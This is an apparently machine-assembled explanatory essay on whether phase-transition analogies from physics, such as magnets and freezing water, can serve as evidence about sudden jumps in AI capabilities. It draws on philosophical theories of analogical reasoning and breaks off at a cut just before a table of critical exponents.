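# When physical analogies such as phase transitions count as evidence about AI development

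## What is being claimed when AI is said to undergo a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is a change in a material from one state to another when an outside condition, such as temperature, crosses a definite value. At ordinary pressure, water freezes at 0 °C and boils at 100 °C, and iron stops being a magnet above about 770 °C. Writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the phrase to describe a network that abruptly masters a task partway through training, abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack, and periods when the technology as a whole seems to change pace.

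Anyone who says that an AI system undergoes a phase transition is arguing from analogy. The physical system is the source, which the argument starts from, and the AI system is the target, which the argument is about. Whether the argument works matters because, if capabilities can arrive in jumps with no earlier signal, tests on current models give poor warning about future ones. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that a model could then move from one class of risk to another before anybody had prepared for it.

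### How a magnet loses its magnetism

Physicists describe a phase transition with two quantities. The control parameter is the one the experimenter varies, which for the iron is its temperature. The order parameter is a measured quantity that distinguishes the phases. For the iron, it is the magnetisation, or how far the atomic magnets inside it, called spins, line up with one another.

Kochmański, Paszkiewicz and Wolski (2013), in *Curie-Weiss magnet*, solve the simplest model in detail. Each spin points up or down, every spin pulls equally on every other, and the energy is lowest when all of them agree. Heat works the other way and scrambles them. (No real magnet has a pull that reaches equally far to every atom, which is the price of a model that anyone can solve.) Write m for the average direction of the spins, so that m = 1 means all up and m = 0 means an even mixture, and write t for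 the temperature divided by its critical value. The model then reduces to one equation:

m = tanh(m/t)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of 1. The right-hand side of the equation is the alignment that a pull of strength m produces at temperature t, and the left-hand side is the alignment that creates the pull. In a stable magnet, the two are equal.

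The easiest way to find a solution is to guess a value of m and keep feeding the result back into the equation. At t = 0.5, starting from m = 1 gives 0.964, 0.959, 0.958 and then settles at about 0.96, so the alignment sustains itself. At t = 2, the same start gives 0.46, 0.23, 0.11 and so on toward zero. The lecture notes *Statistical Physics* (2013) explain this with a graph. Near zero, the S-curve on the right-hand side of the equation has slope 1/t, and the straight line on the left-hand side has slope 1. When t is above 1, the curve starts out shallower than the line and never meets it again, so m = 0 is the only solution. When t is below 1, the curve starts out steeper than the line but flattens because tanh can never exceed 1, so it must cross the line at a second point.

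The table gives the solutions, and another column gives them for the same magnet in a weak outside field that pulls each spin upward with a hundredth of the force fully aligned neighbours would exert.

| t | m without a field | m in a weak field |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.02 |

Without a field, the magnetisation m falls faster and faster as t rises towards 1, reaches zero there and stays at zero. Physicists call this a continuous, or second-order, transition, and the corner in the curve at t = 1 is the critical point. Just below it, m is close to √(3(1 − t)), a curve that meets the axis vertically. Near the critical point the magnet becomes extremely sensitive to small fields, and in more realistic models, where each spin interacts only with its neighbours, fluctuations become correlated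 over all distances.

In an abrupt, or first-order, transition, the order parameter jumps. The same magnet undergoes one at a fixed temperature of t = 0.5 when a weak field changes from pointing down to pointing up. As the field passes through zero, the stable value of m jumps from −0.96 to +0.96. Boiling is also a first-order transition, with the density of the water as the order parameter.

The last column shows no transition. The magnetisation still drops steeply around t = 1, but the curve has no corner and m never quite reaches zero. Kochmański and colleagues note that even an arbitrarily weak field removes the critical point. The change is then a crossover, which is fast but stays smooth however large the magnet is. Someone measuring m at a handful of temperatures, with ordinary experimental error, could easily confuse this curve with one that has a true transition.

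### Why size matters

Strictly, the corner at t = 1 exists only in an infinitely large magnet; in a finite one, every curve is smooth. Lavie and colleagues use a general formula to explain why the change sharpens as a system grows. The odds between two overall states depend on the exponential of the system's size multiplied by the difference in penalty between the states. If that difference is 0.01 per unit of size, a system of size 100 is only 2.7 times as likely to be in the lower-penalty state, so it will often be in the other one. For a system of size 10,000, the factor is about 10⁴³. As the control parameter shifts the penalties, the small system can be found in either state over a wide range of parameter values, while the large one switches at practically a single value.

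The same is true of the magnet. At exactly t = 1, where the infinite magnet has no magnetisation, the typical size of m in a magnet of 100 spins is still about 0.3. With 10,000 spins it is about 0.09, and with a million about 0.03. A glass of water holds some 10²⁵ molecules, so the rounding is too small to see when it freezes. In smaller systems the rounding is large enough to measure, so physicists can compare systems of several sizes and test whether the change sharpens as it should, which they can't do with a single steep curve from a system of one size.

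The amount of warning also depends on the kind of transition. Before a continuous transition, fluctuations in the order parameter grow, so an observer who knows what to measure can see it coming. A first-order transition need not give any such sign, as Lavie and colleagues stress, because the old state can remain stable until another becomes more stable. It can even persist past that point, as very pure water does when it stays liquid below 0 °C. So the claim that AI undergoes phase transitions does not by itself imply that they come without warning.

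### Sharp change and qualitative change

In everyday use, "phase transition" often means only that having more of something made it different in kind. The physicist Philip Anderson summed up that idea in the title of his 1972 essay, "More Is Different". Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who applies the idea to AI, gives examples from many fields. Uranium sustains a nuclear reaction only when there is enough of it, packed densely. Ten thousand cars might cross a stretch of highway in fifteen minutes, while twenty thousand might take over an hour. Nearly everybody in a small population farms or hunts, but most people can specialise in other work once the population is large.

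Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" only when the change is sharp. Uranium has a sharp threshold, whereas specialisation of labour developed gradually, even though a city is very different from a band of foragers. The traffic example is harder to classify, because two measurements cannot show whether the delay jumps or rises gradually between them.

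In physics, too, sharp changes and qualitative changes can occur separately. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, a long review by a condensed-matter physicist, argues that a gas and a liquid do not differ in kind, even though water vapour and liquid water differ enormously in density and boiling is a true discontinuity. One can turn the vapour into liquid without any jump by raising the pressure and temperature together to go around the end of the boiling line. McKenzie also lists glasses among the materials that take on new properties through a smooth crossover. Evidence that a large language model can do things no small one could is therefore evidence of qualitative change, but showing that the change was sharp requires separate evidence.

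### What a neural network is, and what training does to it

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions or more. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word-piece. Training sets the parameters, which start out random. The training program runs the network on examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The program then changes every parameter slightly in the direction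 that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the final losses of many training runs. It is usually a power law, a smooth curve with no special point, in which each tenfold increase in parameters, data or computing power cuts the reducible part of the loss by the same fraction. These laws are empirical, and McKenzie notes that they still lack an accepted explanation.

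### Three claims that share a phrase

When terms from physics are applied to AI, they have to refer to different quantities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes how training time, learning rate or model scale may stand in for temperature, and how accuracy on new examples, or some statistic of the network's internal state or output, may stand in for magnetisation. An author's claim depends on which substitution they make. There are three main cases.

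One claim is that a single network undergoes a phase transition during training. The control parameter is the number of training steps, and the change is a sudden fall in loss or rise in accuracy. The best-known example is grokking, a late and fast switch from memorising the training examples to solving new ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accepts the term "phase transition" for such a curve only if some statistic behaves like an order parameter and changes more sharply as the network's width, the data or the computing power grows. This statistic should preferably be something other than the score being explained, because a jump that appears only in test accuracy may come from the test rather than the network.

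Another claim compares finished models of increasing size. Here the control parameter is the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing power spent on training, and the change is an emergent ability, meaning one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A physicist studying a magnet varies the temperature at one size, then repeats the experiment at a larger size to see whether the curve sharpens. But when model size is itself the control parameter, something else has to serve as system size, and people who make the claim seldom say what.

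A claim that AI undergoes a phase transition can specify the control parameter, the order parameters and the limit, as Lavie and colleagues do for a very small network with one attention layer. Attention is the component of a language model that weights the other words in a text when computing its output at a given position. The network's task is to copy the previous symbol, and the control parameter is the number of training examples. The order parameters measure how evenly attention spreads over the whole text and how strongly it singles out the previous position. In the limit they use, system size is the length of the text multiplied by a scaling factor in the theory, not the network's parameter count. With standard attention, they find a first-order transition at around 300 examples in their main experiment, where the copying pattern appears in one jump and the loss drops. With a simplified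 type called linear attention, a continuous transition comes first and the copying pattern then grows through a crossover. The same task can therefore produce an abrupt change or a gradual one in two slightly different networks. Their theory describes the best solution for each amount of data rather than the route a particular training run takes, though they also check it against ordinary training.

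The remaining claim is about the pace of AI as a technology, or its effect on society. McKenzie writes that when ChatGPT was released, it was as if the field had undergone a "phase transition", and that research on emergent abilities made this view concrete and rigorous. But that research compares models of different sizes. It does not measure the field, and a company releasing a chatbot is a different event from a model crossing a threshold of scale. McKenzie also concedes that researchers have struggled to find agreed measures that show clear discontinuities, and that true discontinuities exist only in the infinite limit.

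Steinhardt's argument has a similar mixture in it. He lists four phase transitions in AI: cheap storage making machine learning practical, around 1995; faster hardware making deep networks practical, around 2015; language models that could learn a task from a few examples in their input, in 2020; and grokking, in 2021. From the shortening gaps he infers that trends in AI will break more and more often. Two of the four are changes in a field of research, one is a difference between models of different sizes, and one happens inside a single training run. Dates of unlike events do not make a series that anybody can extrapolate. (Steinhardt himself warns that selection and recency probably bias the list.)

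Claims about AI as a whole often have no control parameter that anyone has measured. Calendar time cannot serve as one, because nobody can hold it fixed or reverse it, and there is only one history to observe. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund to expect significant, rapid change. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) calls this the early stages of the singularity, and the speech's title, "Inside the Event Horizon", refers to black holes. In July, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had told a machine-learning conference that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) still allows for a future discontinuity, for instance through AI systems that improve themselves. Both discuss sudden change, but neither names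 a quantity with a critical value.

The economist John Quiggin comes closer to naming one in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026). He asks whether the elasticity of demand for computation is above 1, so that total spending on computation rises as its price falls, or below 1, so that spending falls too. He says the value has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. An elasticity of 1 is a genuine threshold, but its effects build up slowly. If the price falls tenfold, an elasticity of 1.1 raises spending by about a quarter and an elasticity of 0.9 lowers it by about a fifth. After a millionfold fall, spending is about four times the original in the first case and a quarter of it in the second. The gap becomes wide only after a very large fall in price, and only if the elasticity holds steady throughout. Quiggin says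 that no one can yet tell which side of the threshold AI is on.

### What an analogy is for

Much of this borrowing is loose, and some critics think it is deliberately so. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, has complained that people choose analogies for AI for the picture they evoke. One commenter replied that an analogy can still serve as weak evidence until someone has a proper model of the system or a good reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to take a base rate.

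LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by a research institute for law and AI, gives independent reason to take the complaint seriously. It collects 55 analogies for AI, from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons, and warns that putting any one of them forward hides the others. It cites a 2011 experiment in which most people favoured policing and punishment whether they read about crime as a "beast" or a "virus", but those who read "virus" gave more weight to public-health measures. Phase transitions also allow a choice of analogy. Somebody who expects a sudden change can compare AI with water turning to ice, and somebody who expects a gradual change can compare it with glass, which stiffens over a range of temperatures as it cools. Both materials really behave this way, so neither comparison shows which one AI resembles.

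LawAI also holds that a metaphor cannot, in a sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That is reasonable for a metaphor that frames a policy debate, but the claim that a particular change sharpens as a particular system grows is either true or false.

How much support an analogy has to give depends on how it is used. The least demanding use is to suggest a hypothesis. A researcher sees the loss drop, thinks of freezing, and looks for an order parameter. Any source will do here, even a bad one, because later work will test the hypothesis. A more demanding use is to make a hypothesis plausible enough to be worth investigating. The most demanding is to confirm it, which means making the claim about the target more probable than it was before.

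The same physical comparison can describe one system exactly and be only a suggestion about another. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a model of memory in which neurons, each either firing or silent, behave like the spins of a disordered magnet, and the strengths of their connections store the memories. For the artificial network, this soon stopped being an analogy. Hopfield's model is mathematically a system of spins, so physicists could apply their methods to it directly, and they calculated that it stores about 0.14 memories per neuron before its recall breaks down. For the brain, the comparison remained a suggestion. The model assumes that connections between neurons are symmetric, which real ones are not. Later studies found that the model's main properties survive without that assumption, but McKenzie reports that in 1989 the physicist Haim Sompolinsky still judged its impact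 on neuroscience to be marginal.

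## What makes an argument from analogy a good one?

Philosophers have worked on this question since Aristotle without finding a rule that separates good analogies from bad ones, but they have learned a good deal about why particular analogies succeed or fail. This section illustrates their ideas with the simplest version of the argument about AI: water freezes abruptly as it cools, so AI abilities will appear abruptly as models grow.

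### The argument as a table

In the 1960s the philosopher of science Mary Hesse began to write arguments of this kind as a table, with one column for the source and one for the target. Paul Bartha, who surveys the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), combines Hesse's table with terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. The freezing-water argument then looks like this:

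| | Water | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Many small parts affect one another | Many small units affect one another |
| | Temperature changes gradually | Size changes gradually from model to model |
| | Cold water is solid and warm water is liquid | Large models can do things that small ones cannot |
| Negative analogy | The water stays the same system as it cools | Each larger model is a new system |
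| | Nothing adjusts the molecules towards a goal | A training program adjusts the parameters to lower the loss |
| Neutral analogy | Two distinct states compete to be the stable one | Not established |
| Conclusion | The change is abrupt | The change will be abrupt |

The positive analogy consists of the known similarities between the source and the target, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart. The argument's conclusion is also part of the neutral analogy until somebody argues for it or tests it.

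Hesse distinguished two ways to read such a table. One can read across a row to compare the source with the target, or down a column to see how the facts about a single system are related, for example whether having many interacting parts is what makes water freeze abruptly. Much of the disagreement among philosophers is about which direction matters more.

### Why counting similarities fails

In 1843, John Stuart Mill argued that every resemblance between two things, unless known to be irrelevant, makes it more probable that they share a further property. If they agree in nine out of ten of their known properties, he put the chance that they share another at nine in ten. Mill applied this only to things we already know well, so he dismissed Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the earth, they circle the sun and turn on an axis.

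One problem with the rule is that there is no settled way to count properties. "Many small parts affect one another" is a single row in the table, but an advocate of the analogy could split it into three (there are many parts, they are small, they interact), and a critic could do the same with the differences. Bartha adds that the listed properties are not a random sample, because people who propose an analogy choose the ones that help their case.

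Even if people agreed on how to count the similarities between two things, the count would include irrelevant ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave an example in 1964. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logic as "has the same length as", said of line segments. In both cases, everything matches itself, matching works in both directions, and two things that both match a third match each other. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that line segments of the same length do so too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans gather.

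### Hesse's conditions and the case of heat

Hesse proposed three conditions to replace counting similarities. The two systems must resemble each other in observable ways, not only in the mathematics that describes them. In the source, the shared properties must be causally linked to the feature that the argument carries over to the target. And the target must not be known to lack any essential property of the source, meaning one closely tied to those causal links.

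Hesse's best example is heat, which passes from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid runs from high pressure to low. Physicists used the comparison to build their theory of heat conduction. A fluid is conserved, meaning that its total amount stays the same as it moves. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat can turn into mechanical work, so it isn't conserved. For Hesse this made the analogy unacceptable, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

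In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of physics John Norton doubts that a causal requirement exposes failed analogies like the one between heat and a fluid. The flow of heat from hot to cold looked like the effect of a fluid, and the analogy seemed strong until experiments such as Joule's turned up new facts.

In other cases the conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour, crooked path and smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracted laboratory electricity, so Franklin guessed that it would also attract lightning. He knew that this attraction went together with the twelve properties in the laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between them. It was still a good argument, and Franklin rightly concluded, "Let the experiment be made."

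### Matching structure

The psychologist Dedre Gentner focused on structure rather than causes. Her structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, holds that an analogy matches the relations between things, not the things themselves. The best match carries over the largest connected system of relations, including relations between relations, such as "this causes that". Gentner calls this quality systematicity. She and her colleagues wrote a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, that searches for such matches.

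Bartha tests systematicity on the argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is cold today, like Antarctica, but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Antarctica therefore matches present-day Mars better than ancient Mars, and by systematicity the analogy should give stronger support for life there now. But cold hinders life, and the Antarctic microbes survive in spite of it. The shared cold makes life there now less likely, which nobody could discover from the pattern of relations alone.

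In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) describes systematicity as a preference people show when they make analogies. People must still evaluate their inferences, which must not contradict anything already known about the target. Some psychologists argue that causal analogies need a separate theory, because people rely on causes to predict outcomes. Defenders of structure-mapping reply that people's inferences follow the same pattern in causal, perceptual and mathematical analogies.

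Taken as psychology, this research also gives a reason to be wary of analogies that come to mind easily. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment in which people had to argue persuasively about a situation whose underlying plot matched that of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of them used the film. When it didn't, 30% did. (Experts do better at retrieving cases that share only the underlying relations, and in ordinary life the two kinds of likeness often go together anyway.)

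### What the source needs in order to show the feature

Bartha's own theory, the articulation model, first requires the person making the argument to state exactly what connects the known facts about the source to the feature in question, whether a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong statistical pattern. Anything essential to that connection is a critical factor. Bartha (2020), in *Norton’s material theory of analogy*, then sets two tests. At least one critical factor must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. A critical factor known to lack a counterpart is a critical difference and defeats the argument, but other differences don't matter, however many there are.

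For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter. If two neighbouring sides add up to 10, a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25, while a 9 by 1 rectangle has an area of only 9. By analogy, the cube might have the largest volume of all boxes with the same total edge length. Bartha assesses this conjecture by checking whether what the proof for rectangles relies on has counterparts for boxes. If sides x and y add up to a constant c, the area is x(c − x). The slope of that expression is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2, so the area is largest when the sides are equal. The proof needs a formula for the area, a fixed sum of sides and a method for finding a maximum. For boxes, the volume is xyz, the total edge length can stay fixed, and calculus can find the maximum of a function of two variables as well as of one. The conjecture about the cube is therefore plausible,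 and it is also true.

Choosing the counterparts takes judgement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartha fixes the box's surface area instead of the length of its edges. The cube still has the largest volume, but the constant quantity is now xy + yz + zx rather than x + y + z, so the proof for rectangles needs more reworking.

Norton objects that the model can never be complete, because it depends on further rules for what counts as a cause, an explanation or a strong correlation, and its users eventually have to rely on intuition. Bartha agrees, but replies that the model was meant to guide a discussion between an advocate and a critic, not to be a logic. He also concedes that it may be too permissive. This is a weakness when the target is poorly understood, because a factor nobody has investigated there cannot count as a critical difference.

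The result is tolerable because passing means only that a conclusion is worth investigating, and many such conclusions turn out to be false. In the nineteenth century, for example, some physicists supposed that hydrogen gives off light at certain frequencies for the same sort of reason that a tuning fork sounds certain notes, so they looked for frequencies in whole-number ratios. Bartha still counts their argument as respectable, although the approach failed and quantum theory later gave a quite different explanation.

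### Facts that cover both systems

Norton thinks it is a mistake to make the rules for judging analogies ever more elaborate. In his view, each good inference from analogy depends on a particular fact that applies to both systems, which he calls the fact of analogy. He thinks scientists should check whether that fact holds.

His simplest case is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, then grow and merge with the bright part. Sunrise on earth similarly reaches the peaks before the plains, and Galileo concluded that the points were mountain tops. The further ahead of the edge a point first lit up, the higher it had to be, and Galileo used the geometry of triangles to calculate a height of about four miles for the tallest. Norton's fact of analogy here is that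 straight rays of sunlight cast shadows on both bodies. The earth itself matters little to the argument. A head turning in a room lit by a lantern would have served as well, since the light would reach the tip of the nose first. Resemblance alone would have been a poor guide, because some of the moon's depressions look like seas but contain no water.

Norton observes that when engineers rely on an analogy, they measure how far it holds. A hot gas in a pipe loses momentum to the walls through friction and also loses heat to them. The Reynolds analogy treats the two processes as the same. In its modern form it is an equation, f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St measures the rate of heat transfer. Friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer, so the equation would be very useful if it held everywhere. Measurements showed that it is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow but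 fails for liquids and for any fluid that flows smoothly.

Bartha accepts this analysis for Galileo and for pipes but thinks it covers too few cases, because researchers often don't yet know the general fact and are trying to find it. The physicists who looked for whole-number ratios had no independent grounds for thinking that atoms behaved like tuning forks. Their guess was unwarranted by Norton's standard, but it was still sensible to look. Bartha's account seems to help at an earlier stage of an inquiry, in deciding whether an idea deserves a test, while Norton's seems the better guide to whether anybody should believe it.

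What sort of fact would make an inference by analogy certain? Todd Davies and Stuart Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), give an answer using two second-hand cars. Both are 1982 Ford Mustangs of the same design, with the same engine and in the same condition. If one is worth $3,500, so is the other. If one is red, nothing follows about the colour of the other. The two inferences have the same form and start from the same similarities. The difference is that make, model, design, engine, condition and year together fix a car's value but not its colour. Davies and Russell call such a relation a determination rule. If F stands for the list of factors and G for the result, the rule is that for any two cases x and y:

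if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

The rule makes the inference deductively valid, but it doesn't give the second car's price unless someone checks the price of the first. Davies and Russell insist on this because the source would be redundant if general knowledge already gave the answer for the target. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) adds a statistical counterpart, called uniformity, for probabilistic reasoning.

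The main objection is that researchers seldom have such a rule when they need an analogy. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then humans showed that it was an effective painkiller. Nobody could have listed every factor that determines what a drug does, and finding out about unknown factors is one reason researchers test drugs on animals.

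### When only the equations match

Hesse's demand for observable likeness matters for AI because many physical analogies for AI consist of shared mathematics. Two systems are formally analogous when the same mathematics describes both. For example, the voltage difference along a wire is the current times a constant (Ohm's law), and the pressure difference along a pipe is the flow rate times a constant (Poiseuille's law). These are the same equation, with pressure in place of voltage and flow rate in place of current.

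Hesse thought a formal match was not enough. Mathieu's equation describes both an elliptical membrane and the balance of an acrobat, but she considered this analogy useless for prediction because the corresponding terms have nothing in common. Norton finds her requirement that corresponding terms be similar too restrictive. The analogy between gravity and electrostatics is also formal, since it consists in the two fields obeying the same law apart from a sign, yet it proved very fruitful.

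The philosopher Mark Steiner took the case for formal analogies further by arguing that physicists in the early twentieth century succeeded with mathematical similarities that had no known physical basis. For example, Erwin Schrödinger guessed the form of a relativistic wave equation by purely mathematical substitutions. Steiner called these analogies "Pythagorean" and thought their success should puzzle us. Bartha replies that one can break such reasoning into steps and find a physical basis for at least one of them.

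Doreen Fraser then produced a case that seems to resist this treatment. Physicists developed renormalisation-group methods, which track how the description of a system changes with the scale of observation, with the help of analogies between classical statistical mechanics and quantum field theory. Fraser finds substantial physical differences between the two fields and concludes that the reasoning was formal throughout. Bartha thinks physicists can't justify such analogies simply by pointing to their good record, because nobody has specified what the successful ones have in common.

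An analogy is uncontroversial when both systems are known to obey the same equation, because whatever follows from the equation holds for both. This was true of Hopfield's artificial network, and it is why engineers can work out the stresses in a twisted structure from measurements on flowing water. The dispute is about cases where the equation holds in the source and people are guessing that something like it holds in the target. Fraser's example is a good reason to let mathematicians and physicists try such guesses. In her example, they mostly carried over a method and could judge it by its results in the new field, and a factual claim about AI also needs results from AI.

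### Why plausibility is not yet confirmation

Bartha's tests are meant to show that a hypothesis is worth investigating. Whether an analogy can also make it more probable than before is a separate matter, and Bartha sees several obstacles. Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, and for them evidence E confirms a hypothesis H when

Pr(H given E and K) > Pr(H given K)

where K is everything already known. The facts in an argument from analogy are usually part of K. People knew that water freezes abruptly long before anybody built a language model. Adding that fact to K changes nothing, so the two probabilities are equal and there is no confirmation. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Bartha mentions two further difficulties. It is hard to squeeze a whole analogy into one statement E, and a brand-new hypothesis may have no earlier probability for the evidence to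 raise.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen has an argument against adopting any rule for believing a hypothesis more strongly simply because one has heard an analogy. People who follow a rule that raises their confidence without new evidence will accept a set of bets as fair even though they are certain to lose overall.

Some Bayesians answer that an analogy helps to set the starting probability. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 0.1%, and an experiment gives a result 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 2%. If a good analogy had persuaded people to start at 5%, the same result would have raised the probability to about 51%. The analogy makes a large difference, but only because somebody did the experiment. A more liberal answer lets people revise their starting probabilities whenever they notice a good comparison, as archaeologists do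 when they reinterpret old finds. This avoids van Fraassen's objection by giving up on rules, so it gives no way to tell a reasonable revision from an unreasonable one. A third answer is to get new evidence from experiments on a stand-in system, which the next section covers.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes looked for an assumption about the world that would let similarities raise probabilities. He supposed that the many properties we observe arise from a limited number of underlying ones, which he called generators. If so, properties come in a finite number of groups, and there is some chance that a property we haven't yet checked belongs to the same group as those we have. Keynes didn't need to be certain of this supposition, only to give it some initial probability that experience could then raise. But Hesse pointed out that his scheme works only where there are no known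 differences between the things compared. If those differences (the negative analogy) are non-trivial, as they certainly are between water and language models, the similarities leave the probability unchanged.

Keynes also worried that the same property might arise from different generators in different cases. An abrupt rise in a test score, for example, can come from the network or from the way the test is marked. Even if AI abilities did appear abruptly, that alone would not show that they did so for the same reason that ice does.

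### Does freezing water tell us anything about AI?

Liquid water and ice are two distinct arrangements of the same molecules. Each has a free energy, a quantity that combines the arrangement's energy with its disorder, and the arrangement with the lower free energy is stable. At 0 °C the two free energies are equal. A thousandth of a degree lower, ice's is lower by only about a hundred-thousandth of the typical thermal energy per molecule. But the odds between the two states depend on the exponential of the total difference, which for the 10²⁵ molecules in a glass of water is about 10²⁰ times that thermal energy. So a tiny change in temperature can change which state is stable. Water freezes abruptly because it has two distinct states, a quantity that determines which is stable, a control parameter that shifts the balance between them, and an enormous number of molecules.

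The positive analogy in the table includes the many interacting parts and the gradually changing control parameter, but not the two competing states or the quantity that determines which one occurs. Glass also has many interacting parts and cools gradually, but it stiffens over a range of temperatures. The listed similarities are therefore not enough to make freezing abrupt, so the argument does not meet Hesse's causal condition. Hesse might also consider it an essential difference that the water remains the same system as it cools, whereas each larger model is a new system.

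The argument gets further under structure-mapping. Temperature corresponds to model size, liquid to lacking an ability and ice to having it, so "gradual cooling causes abrupt freezing" maps easily onto AI. But glass stiffens gradually as it cools, and that relation maps just as easily and leads to the opposite conclusion. The argument runs into trouble at Gentner's evaluation step, which compares the inference with what is known about the target. Scaling laws describe a loss that falls smoothly as models grow. This doesn't rule out abilities appearing abruptly, because an average over many kinds of text can hide a jump in one of them, but it doesn't support that conclusion either.

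Davies and Russell would ask for a determination rule, in this case that any two systems with many interacting parts and a gradually changing control parameter either both change abruptly or both change gradually. That rule is false, because water freezes abruptly while molten glass hardens gradually. Adding more detail to the rule may not fix it, since even a weak outside field can turn a magnet's transition into a crossover. AI systems can be equally sensitive, as Lavie and colleagues found when they changed the type of attention in their small network.

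On Norton's account, the analogy lacks a fact that covers both water and large language models. Someone might establish one by showing that a model has two competing solutions to a task and that the switch between them sharpens as some measure of size increases. The comparison with water would then be unnecessary, as the comparison with the earth became in Galileo's case. Lavie and colleagues come close to showing this for their small network, and their evidence is a calculation about the network, checked against training.

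Bartha's tests are the most lenient. In training, the loss helps to decide between solutions, although the training program only moves downhill from wherever it starts and may not find the best one. On a generous reading, that is enough overlap. The number of molecules is harder to match. Model size already corresponds to temperature, so something else has to correspond to system size, and the simple argument doesn't propose anything. The argument therefore isn't yet a hypothesis worth testing, though it would become one if an advocate proposed a match for system size and two competing solutions for a particular ability.

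### Four questions for any physical analogy

The accounts disagree about what an analogy is, but their successes and failures suggest the same checks:

1. What produces the feature in the source?
2. Is that producer known to be present in the target, and how does anybody know?
3. Is there a critical difference?
4. What would researchers observe in the target if the analogy failed?

In the 1930s, nuclear physicists compared the nucleus of an atom to a drop of liquid, an analogy that one can put to all four. In a drop, the deeper molecules pull those near the surface inwards. This creates surface tension, which holds the drop together and gives it an energy proportional to its surface area. A nucleus made of A particles has a volume roughly proportional to A, so its surface area is roughly proportional to A^(2/3), and a formula fitted to measured nuclear energies does contain a term proportional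 to A^(2/3). There were also serious differences. Molecules in a drop behave like ordinary localised particles, whereas the particles in a nucleus obey quantum mechanics, and nobody could tell in advance which conclusions this would invalidate.

The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf, whose assessment Norton describes, suspected that the analogy between a nucleus and a liquid drop was superficial, and compared its predictions with measurements. If a nucleus vibrated like a drop, it could have only certain energies, but the predicted gaps between those energies were too large. A drop-like nucleus should also split easily when the electrical repulsion between its protons nearly overcomes the surface tension. The calculated limit is Z²/A = 42.2, where Z is the number of protons and A is the total number of protons and neutrons. Uranium-238, with 92 protons, has a value of about 36, close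 enough to the limit that it should split easily, and here the model agreed well with experiment.

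## When can results from one system confirm a claim about a different one?

Blatt and Weisskopf could test the comparison between a nucleus and a liquid drop because they had measurements of nuclei. Sometimes there are no measurements of the target, as with the radiation from a black hole or the abilities of a network that nobody has trained yet. An experiment on the source would then have to replace measurements of the target. Physics has one case where this clearly works and another that philosophers still dispute.

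### Fluids and magnets

As water and steam heat up together under pressure, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapour denser, until the two become indistinguishable at a critical point, 374 °C. In the nineteenth century Thomas Andrews found a similar critical point in carbon dioxide. Thirty years later Pierre Curie noticed that iron losing its magnetism looked similar, as Pelissetto and Vicari (2002) recount in their review, *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*. Lev Landau later described both changes with a single theory, which was broadly correct but predicted the wrong numerical values.

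These numbers are critical exponents, which describe how steeply quantities change near the critical point. Just below it, the magnetisation is proportional to (1 − t)^β, where t is again the temperature divided by its critical value. In a fluid, the difference in density between liquid and vapour takes the place of the magnetisation. The exponent γ describes how fast a magnet's sensitivity to a weak field, or a fluid's compressibility, grows near the critical point. The exponent ν describes how fast the distance over which fluctuations are correlated grows. The table compares calculated values with measurements that Pelissetto and Vicari collected, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s. The magnets are uniaxial, so their spins line up along a single axis.

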